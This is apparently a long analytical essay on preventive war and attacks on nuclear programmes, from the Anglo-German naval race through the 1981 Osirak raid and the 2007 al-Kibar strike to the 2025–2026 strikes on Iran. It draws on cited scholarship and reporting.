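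The dangerous period comes before a state has forces that can survive an attack. A state with only a few exposed weapons may lose them all in one attack, so it has a reason to use them early, and its rival has a reason to attack before they become safe. Even a large arsenal can have this weakness. Ellsberg cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who warned in 1959 that American retaliation after a surprise attack might do less damage than the Russians had suffered in past wars. A state with no nuclear weapons is even more exposed, as the Soviet Union was during the American monopoly.

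### Two races before nuclear weapons

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the effort, expected the fleet to pass through a "danger zone", in which it would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Some British officers considered attacking while the fleet was still weak. Admiral John Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in 1904, suggested to Edward VII that Britain should "Copenhagen" the German fleet in port, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 and carried off the Danish fleet. The king told him he must be mad, but rumours of such a raid still alarmed people in Germany.

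Britain chose to outbuild Germany instead. Germany also had to maintain a large army, so Britain had more money to spend on ships, and its leaders had good reason to think they could keep their lead. In terms of Fearon's model, they could prevent the loss of power without a war. By 1914 a surprise raid had also become much less practical. Jervis notes that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected fleets in harbour, and that both navies began the war by preparing to defend themselves. Even after racing hard for more than a decade, neither had much to gain from striking first.

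On land the opposite was true. Russia was expanding its army and building railways towards Germany, and was due to complete its main programme around 1917. German war plans depended on beating France before Russia could fully mobilise, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened to make them useless. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, recalled that in the spring of 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged him to bring about a war soon, while Germany could still win it. Jagow wrote this after the war, so it is weaker evidence than a record from the time, though it fits what other German leaders were saying about Russia.

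European leaders also believed that attackers had the advantage. Prussia had won quick victories under Bismarck, and most governments expected the next war to be short too. Both sides thought that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so. Bismarck once described preventive war as "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let its enemy choose the moment.

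These beliefs about attack were wrong. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, so there was less reason to strike first in 1914 than leaders supposed. Jervis argues that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Even with these beliefs, German leaders did not put striking first above everything else, since they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Fear of what Russia would become by 1917 seems to explain their willingness to risk war better than fear of an imminent Russian attack does.

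### Do arms races lead to war?

Historians remember the races that ended badly, so a few well-known cases cannot show whether races usually make war more likely. To test this, *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) examined 99 disputes between states. It measured how fast each side's military power had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both had been building rapidly. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after a race, but in only 3 of the other 71.

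Critics objected to how Wallace measured races and chose disputes. He had split conflicts among several states into pairs, so one world war could count as many races that ended in war. Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and found almost no link between arms races and escalation to war. There were so few wars that chance alone would produce a difference as large as Diehl's about three times in ten.

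Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) combined the competing measures of an arms race with the competing lists of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arming and war in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table gives one of these results, using Diehl's measure of a race and a wider set of disputes between major states.

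| Study | War after a race | War without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Sample's figures, disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to end in war as other disputes. But nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed a race ended without war, a much larger share than Wallace found.

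All three studies start with disputes, so they leave out arms races that deterred them. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by studying pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, so the omission does not seem to account for the earlier results. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro likewise found that even sharp increases in military spending add only a little deterrence.

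It is harder to show that the races themselves caused the wars. States arm when they expect to fight, so hostility could cause both the race and the war. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this by modelling disputes and wars as separate steps, but no statistical adjustment can fully account for how hostile two governments were. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, had already argued that researchers needed a better theory of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Nioutsikos, who examines the rivalry between Greece and Turkey, attributes the stalemate in such research to the difficulty of identifying motives. This is a particular problem for studying preventive attack, because a count of wars does not show whether the attacker feared its rival's future strength, expected an imminent attack or simply wanted territory.

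## Why have states usually held back from attacking nuclear programmes?

A government that plans to bomb a particular factory often leaves records, which makes its motives easier to trace. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or cabinet-level official had authorised one that never took place, asked another government to join one, or argued for one in private.

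Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, and most took place during wars already under way. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen strikes since 1941. As of 2012, only two had come in peacetime, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012): Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

### What predicts an attack

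Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state is more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider it, if the two states have fought before, if the target is highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverge. Past violent conflict has a coefficient of 2.845 in their main results, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because there are so few cases. On a logistic scale, the 95 per cent range runs from roughly doubling the odds to multiplying them by more than a hundred. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the original code on the same data and got the same coefficient, which confirms the arithmetic but not how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified their cases.

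The finding about autocracies is harder to interpret. Fuhrmann notes that no state has bombed the nuclear programme of a democracy that lacked nuclear weapons, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built or thought about building a bomb. But several of these democracies were American allies, which may have protected them more than their form of government did. States have also considered attacking democracies' nuclear facilities. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian facilities in 1984.

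In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire twice in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Although the bombing counts against the forecast, it is consistent with their theory that past fighting between states makes such attacks more likely.

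Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter attacks, and that concern about international condemnation does not seem to either. Yet Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Both claims could be true, because a government that plans an attack and then drops it out of fear still counts as having seriously considered one. A test that combines plans with attacks can therefore show which programmes alarm governments, but finding out what stops them at the last step requires the records of particular decisions.

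### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

Some Americans wanted to use force to preserve their country's nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders often advocated it cryptically because Americans were proud of never striking first.

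Supporters of preventive war became bolder after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 and the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

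Anderson's confidence was misplaced, because American intelligence knew little about those sites. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb the next month, so leaders who believed they had years to decide had already lost their chance to stop it.

American officials also doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, reached a similar conclusion. It predicted that the Soviet Union would survive an atomic attack and still be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia, and it said many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It rejected preventive attack and recommended a large military build-up instead,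 but it accepted preemption, meaning that American forces should strike first, if possible, once a Soviet attack was on its way.

President Eisenhower considered the case for preventive war in 1953 but rejected it publicly the following year, telling reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. His national security policy of late 1954 ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

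The Soviet Union went on to build a vast arsenal and never attacked the United States or Western Europe. However, it came close to nuclear war with the United States over Cuba in 1962, so luck may have helped prevent an attack.

### The United States and China, 1960–1964

President Kennedy was more alarmed by China's programme than Eisenhower had been by the Soviet one. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). Kennedy feared that a test would undermine America's position in Asia, and officials worried that India and Japan would build bombs in response.

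William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities. Foster once raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on them. Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014) interprets this as a bombing that Washington might have arranged with Moscow.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban, including sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. China might retaliate, and even if force made it sign a treaty, nothing would guarantee its compliance. LeMay thought Soviet support could make the difference between a wider war and a quick Chinese surrender.

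Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China and stopped helping its nuclear programme. In May 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin would not discuss China and instead complained about a planned NATO missile force that would give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions. Kennedy considered giving up the missile force in exchange for Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected.

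In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that having the bomb would make China more restrained, since those without it shouted loudest. Burr and Richelson suggest that he could not risk being caught plotting against another communist state.

Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid on China's nuclear programme. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the plant at Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, he wanted plans that relied less on hope. By December 1963 the US Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

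His doubts were justified, because American intelligence was badly wrong about the target. Analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium and misidentified Baotou as the site of a plutonium reactor. China used enriched uranium instead. Analysts thought the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from finished, but it produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed Lanzhou, the most important plant.

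Robert Johnson, a China specialist at the State Department who wrote the most thorough analysis of the problem, argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. The United States could hit China without being hit in return, so he thought Chinese leaders would probably use their weapons to deter an attack on their own territory. He did expect China to gain some political influence over its neighbours.

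In April 1964 an American analysis examined the options for attacking China's nuclear plants. It concluded that destroying them might discourage India and Japan from building bombs, but would probably delay China by only four or five years. American planners might not know where all the plants were, and China could rebuild them underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

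George Rathjens, an official at Foster's agency, later argued that Johnson had underestimated the danger. He pointed out that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, and he thought Johnson gave too little weight to the effect on other countries' nuclear plans.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test its bomb. They preferred this to an unprovoked American attack, but left open the option of bombing the plants if war broke out for another reason. Bundy approached Dobrynin again, who treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. Burr and Richelson think Johnson's wish to avoid a wider war in Asia mattered a great deal, and that the coming election probably mattered too. The test took place on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had written that it could happen at any time but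 would probably come within six to eight months.

The aggression Kennedy feared did not follow, although China's rhetoric about nuclear war had been alarming. The fear about other countries was better founded, since China's bomb was one of India's reasons for developing the nuclear device it tested in 1974. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. That seems likely, although nobody can know whether a four-year delay would have changed India's decision. We also cannot know what Kennedy would have done, because he died before Johnson finished his study of an attack.

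### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union was the one threatening China. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed and killed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, according to CNA, an American research organisation. More fighting followed, and Soviet leaders repeatedly offered talks while hinting that they might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities.

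China already had the bomb by then, so a Soviet strike could not have prevented it from becoming a nuclear power. At most, a strike could have destroyed China's arsenal while it was still small. Soviet experts had helped plan some of the Chinese plants in the 1950s, so Moscow probably knew more about its targets than Washington had.

It is unclear how seriously Soviet leaders considered an attack. In an assessment reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), American officers reported that the Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years. They thought this might be a precaution, or preparation for a strike on China's nuclear and missile sites. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, a KGB officer also asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. He may have been looking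 for permission, or he may have expected the question to reach Beijing and frighten the Chinese.

If the Soviet threats were meant to frighten China's leaders, they worked. China had dismissed the early threats, but the Soviet approaches to foreign governments made them credible, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, and its leaders left Beijing. Border talks began in October 1969. If the Soviet Union mainly wanted talks, it then had little reason to attack.

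Some writers credit the United States with preventing a Soviet attack on China in 1969. History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian* reports Liu Chenshan's claim that the Soviet Union backed down only after Washington warned that an attack would start a third world war. This account needs caution, because Burr and Richelson cite a very different argument, that President Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike.

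China kept its arsenal and did not use it against the Soviet Union. But the Soviet threats hurt Moscow by giving Chinese leaders another reason to seek better relations with the United States. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* dates the first signs of that change to autumn 1968, so the crisis probably sped it up without causing it.

### The United States and North Korea, 1994

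The North Korean crisis began when international inspectors found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In spring 1994 it also began removing spent fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon. Fuhrmann records that William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said the United States had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

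American planners knew where the reactor was and expected to be able to destroy it, but they did not know whether North Korea had already separated some plutonium and hidden it elsewhere. A strike could therefore keep the arsenal small but could not guarantee that North Korea had no bomb.

Retaliation was the larger obstacle to attacking North Korea's nuclear programme. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. The United States was preparing sanctions and reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter returned from Pyongyang in June 1994 with an offer to negotiate. In October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

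There was no war, but the agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, the freeze on plutonium production lasted about eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's nuclear programme.

### What stopped them

In each of the American cases, the rival had little or no ability to strike the United States but could hurt people Washington had promised to protect. The Soviet army could march into Western Europe, China could attack Taiwan, and North Korea could shell Seoul. A state may therefore hold back because its allies are vulnerable, even when it has little to fear for its own territory.

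American planners also doubted that they could destroy enough to make an attack worthwhile. Israel had an easier task in Iraq and Syria because, as Fuhrmann points out, each programme depended on one main facility. A programme with several plants, some of them perhaps unknown, is much harder to stop. The attacker faces the full political and military consequences but may delay the programme by only a few years.

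Governments that consider an attack often look for a partner, as several cases in Fuhrmann's survey show.

| Years | State considering an attack | Target | Partner it approached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | Soviet Union | Partner declined, no attack |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | United States | Partner declined, no attack |
| 1977–81 | Israel | Iraq | Iran | Partner declined, Israel attacked alone |
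| 1981 | Libya | Israel | Iraq and Soviet Union | Little interest, no attack |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Israel | India called it off |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | United States | Partner declined, Israel attacked alone |

A partner can supply bases or aircraft and share the blame. The United States could have bombed China without Soviet help, but it wanted Soviet consent to reduce the risk of a wider war. Israel acted alone against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It had fought both countries before and could cripple each one's programme in a single raid.

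Fear of a political backlash can be enough by itself to prevent an attack. In 2007 President George W. Bush thought the American air force could easily destroy the Syrian reactor, but he refused Israel's request to do so because he expected a severe backlash against bombing a country without warning. Indian officials said fear of condemnation was one reason India did not attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. These cases are hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that such concerns do not matter, unless the concerns affect only the final decision.

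Leaders also held back when they came to believe that they could deter a nuclear-armed rival, which gave them much less reason to attack. Kennedy and Robert Johnson disagreed more about what China would do with a bomb than about whether it would get one. Johnson trusted American nuclear superiority to deter China, so in the terms of Fearon's model he expected a much smaller loss of power than Kennedy did.

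### The cases that leave no trace

A list of attacks and abandoned plans leaves out the programmes that the threat of attack stopped before anyone planned one. If a government gives up its nuclear ambitions because it expects to be bombed, no strike takes place and there may be no record of the reason. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts that governments will give up in this way when a programme is easy to see. The threat of attack may therefore have prevented more nuclear programmes than the small number of strikes suggests.

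It is difficult to say how many governments have given up nuclear programmes because they feared attack. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, and some American officials said it did so for fear of being invaded too. But Libya had been trying to escape sanctions for years and had approached Britain and the United States before the invasion began. Governments that yield to threats also have good reason to deny it.

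Secrecy also hides some of the plans. In a 1964 interview, Foster described Kennedy's interest in an attack, but the interview stayed classified until 1994. Robert Johnson's study of the options was still secret when Burr and Richelson wrote in 2000. States that never open their archives may have considered attacks that researchers don't know about and so can't count.

The good outcomes in the cases above are only weak evidence that restraint is generally safe. Leaders held back when they thought that an attack would have severe consequences or that they could tolerate the rival's bomb, so these may have been the cases in which waiting was wisest. Israeli leaders judged differently about Iraq and Syria, and we cannot conclude from the Chinese case that they were wrong.

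A government that leaves a reactor alone may still use force against the country that owns it. Sobek, Foster and Robison find that states with nuclear weapons programmes face a greater risk of military conflict before they complete them. Some of those conflicts may have had a preventive motive even though nobody bombed a nuclear plant.

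## Did bombing nuclear facilities stop the programmes?

Nobody tested the American estimate that bombing would delay China's nuclear programme by only four or five years. Other states have bombed nuclear facilities, but people still disagree about what most of those strikes achieved.

The time a programme loses to a strike can be a misleading measure of success, because the government may respond by committing more money and people. Suppose a programme is eight years from a bomb and a strike destroys three years' worth of work. At the old pace, the government would now need eleven years. If it doubles the pace, it needs five and a half, and gets its bomb two and a half years sooner than if nobody had attacked.

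A strike may also leave the attacker knowing less about the programme, if inspectors leave or the owner rebuilds in secret. And the delay from a strike has to be compared with what would have happened without it. If inspections or technical failures would have stopped the programme anyway, even complete destruction of the target gained the attacker nothing.

### Sixteen attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. It finds that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The finding on peacetime attacks rests on only two cases, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

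Fuhrmann describes the results of several of the attacks.

| Year | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Allied aircraft | Vemork heavy-water plant, Norway | Production set back by a few months |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Unfinished Bushehr power plant, Iran | Damage of varying severity |
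| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi nuclear sites | Heavy damage at some, none at others |
| 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | One method of enrichment significantly curtailed |
| 2007 | Israel | Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Heavy damage before it could start up |

The Gulf War of 1991 is the clearest example of poor intelligence. The United States bombed Iraq for weeks, but some nuclear facilities were left undamaged, partly because the Americans did not know that these sites existed or where they were.

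A strike can also delay a programme indirectly. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that an attack may stigmatise the programme, making foreign suppliers less willing to help. Their example is France, which stopped aiding Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid.

### The raid on Osirak

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, dates Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to 1971, when it feared that Israel had them. Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a research reactor much less suited to the purpose. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, nevertheless said publicly that September that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

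Israeli agents tried sabotage before Israel turned to bombing. Israeli leaders were divided about a raid. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*, the opponents included the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, and the opposition leader, Shimon Peres. They feared that even a successful strike would only postpone the problem and would turn international opinion against Israel. Weizman resigned, and Prime Minister Begin took over the defence ministry.

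Israel's attack on Iraq in June 1981 went almost perfectly as a military operation, but its effect on Iraq's chances of getting a bomb is much less clear. In less than two minutes, the pilots destroyed the larger of Iraq's two French-built reactors and suffered no casualties. People who favour strikes on other countries have cited the attack ever since.

### Could the reactor have given Iraq a bomb?

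Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in or around Osirak's core to make plutonium there. Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made each year. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who in 2004 wrote what Reiter considers the best-argued defence of the raid. The last column of the table shows how long it would have taken to make 5 kilograms, the least that even a very sophisticated bomb would need.

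| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | About 10 weeks |

Iraq may not have been able to build a bomb with so little plutonium, so it would probably have taken longer than estimated. The CIA thought Iraq could have raised its plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the reactor core with uranium, but would have found this difficult to hide.

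Reiter thinks Iraq would have been caught making plutonium for a bomb. Enough for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians worked at the site all the time and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have visited every two to four weeks. The work would also have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied, so France could have stopped it by refusing to send more.

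Critics of this view doubted that inspections would have worked. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after the Iranian raid, and nobody had yet settled the detailed inspection rules for the new reactor. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout the dispute and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His case seems strong for the early 1980s but is weaker for later years, because Iraq's agreement to let French technicians inspect the site ran only until 1989.

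### What Iraq did next

Saddam imprisoned his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. Three months after the raid, he brought Jafar back to work on the nuclear programme and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar eventually ran the programme, which, according to Reiter, grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

These figures should be treated with caution because Reiter takes them from Jafar and another former Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, whom several people who knew the programme have accused of exaggeration or worse. The growth also reflects more than Saddam's determination. After losing the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs). This requires a great deal of industrial equipment, so Iraq would have had to spend more even if it had wanted a bomb no more than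 before.

The new route was slow. Iraq planned to build a thousand centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but by August 1990 it had only one that worked. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and would have been producing enough for three more each year by 1997.

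Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, therefore calls the effects of the raid mixed. It forced Iraq onto a harder and slower path, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter disagrees on the last point, writing that Saddam had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb, though his source is again Hamza.

The raid also made Iraq's work harder to detect. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was destroyed while Iraq built secret facilities elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Is the Success of Israel’s Attack on Osirak a Myth?* quotes the historian Avner Cohen, who says that Israeli intelligence took nearly a decade to discover the new programme.

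### The case that the raid worked

Those who call the raid a success point out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Tamsett argued that the switch to enrichment gave Iraq problems it could not overcome. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official, thought Israel had delayed Saddam just long enough for the war and the inspections after it to stop him for good. Estimates of the delay range from three to 15 years. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* quotes "three to four years", and the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak suggested 15 in 2002.

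Reiter answers that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case. Its scientists had not yet worked out how to make the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, or how to make the weapon small enough for a plane or missile to carry. A plutonium bomb would have posed the same problems.

Pollack's argument also depends on luck, because nobody in 1981 could have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and lose a war over it. Betts (2006), in *The Osirak Fallacy*, thinks Saddam might have had a nuclear weapon if he had waited one more year before invading. On Jafar's and Albright's estimates, he would have needed several more years but would still have built one.

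France's refusal to rebuild the reactor is better evidence that the raid worked, though it is hard to say how much the raid influenced the decision. François Mitterrand, who had become president less than a month before the attack, was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports than previous French leaders. France had also already developed a less dangerous fuel that it wanted Iraq to accept.

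Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by Israel's stated aim of destroying the reactor, but says it could be considered a strategic failure in the longer term. That seems fair, because although Israel may have gained some years, the raid replaced a programme that had French technicians inside it with one that Israel could not see.

### Syria, 2007

The strongest evidence that bombing can stop a nuclear programme is Israel's destruction of Syria's al-Kibar reactor in September 2007. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and had not yet started it up. Afterwards Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more about the plant, and it is not known to have built another. Few leaders condemned Israel, and some observers concluded that other governments were secretly pleased.

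Syria's programme depended on one main site, as Iraq's had in 1981. But Iraq had thousands of scientists and engineers and, in time, billions of dollars to spend. Syria relied much more heavily on a foreign supplier, and Israel's attack exposed that supplier's involvement. To replace the reactor, Syria would have had to find someone willing to sell it another one under international scrutiny.

It is also harder to argue for Syria than for Iraq that something other than an attack would have stopped the project. Osirak was a declared reactor under international safeguards, and the inspectors and French technicians there could have raised the alarm. Syria had hidden al-Kibar from the IAEA, and neither group was present.

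We cannot credit Israel's 2007 strike with all the years Syria has since gone without the reactor. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and the government would have struggled to rebuild a reactor during it. The war might also have left a finished reactor in the hands of a rebel group. That strengthens the case for the strike in hindsight, but Israel could not have foreseen it.

### Iran, June 2025

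Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria. It had several nuclear sites, some of them deep underground, and its own scientists could rebuild what it lost. For these reasons, Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that an attack was unlikely to work.

According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report, the agency's board declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States joined in on 22 June and struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* reports that a heavy-water research reactor at Khondab was also damaged.

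President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, and his administration claimed to have set it back by years, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s Iran War Is a Bigger Bust Than We Knew*. American intelligence estimates imply a shorter delay of about six months. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme* reports that before the attack, intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they raised this to between nine months and a year. These figures come from unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them.

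The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and replacing them could well take years. But Iran had already enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent, which the IAEA calculates would be enough for ten bombs if enriched to the 90 per cent that a bomb needs. Most of the enrichment work goes into reaching 60 per cent, so Iran could do the rest with far fewer centrifuges than it had lost.

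Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. The IAEA believes about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, but has been unable to check. Before the attack, its inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day. They stopped work when the bombing began, and the agency withdrew them all at the end of June for their safety.

Iran's president then signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attackers had spared. The next day the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

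### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Preventing an Iranian bomb was one of Trump's main reasons for the war. But the United States mainly struck Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel hit several nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April.

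In May, American intelligence agencies still thought that Iran needed up to a year to build a bomb, as they had in the summer of 2025. One explanation is that the attackers had few nuclear targets left that they could destroy easily and safely. The New Republic reported that the war had by then cost the United States at least $25 billion and killed thousands of people. The White House argued that the war had destroyed the arms industry that shielded Iran's nuclear work. Destroying that industry may make a later strike easier, but it does not eliminate uranium that the attackers cannot find or reach.

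The war also halted inspections again. According to Mehr News Agency's *گروسی*, the IAEA stopped all its fieldwork in Iran in February and resumed it only at the Bushehr power plant, around the beginning of June. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The same month, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb.

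On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors can no longer account for 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of lower-enriched uranium, according to the Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The American government was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

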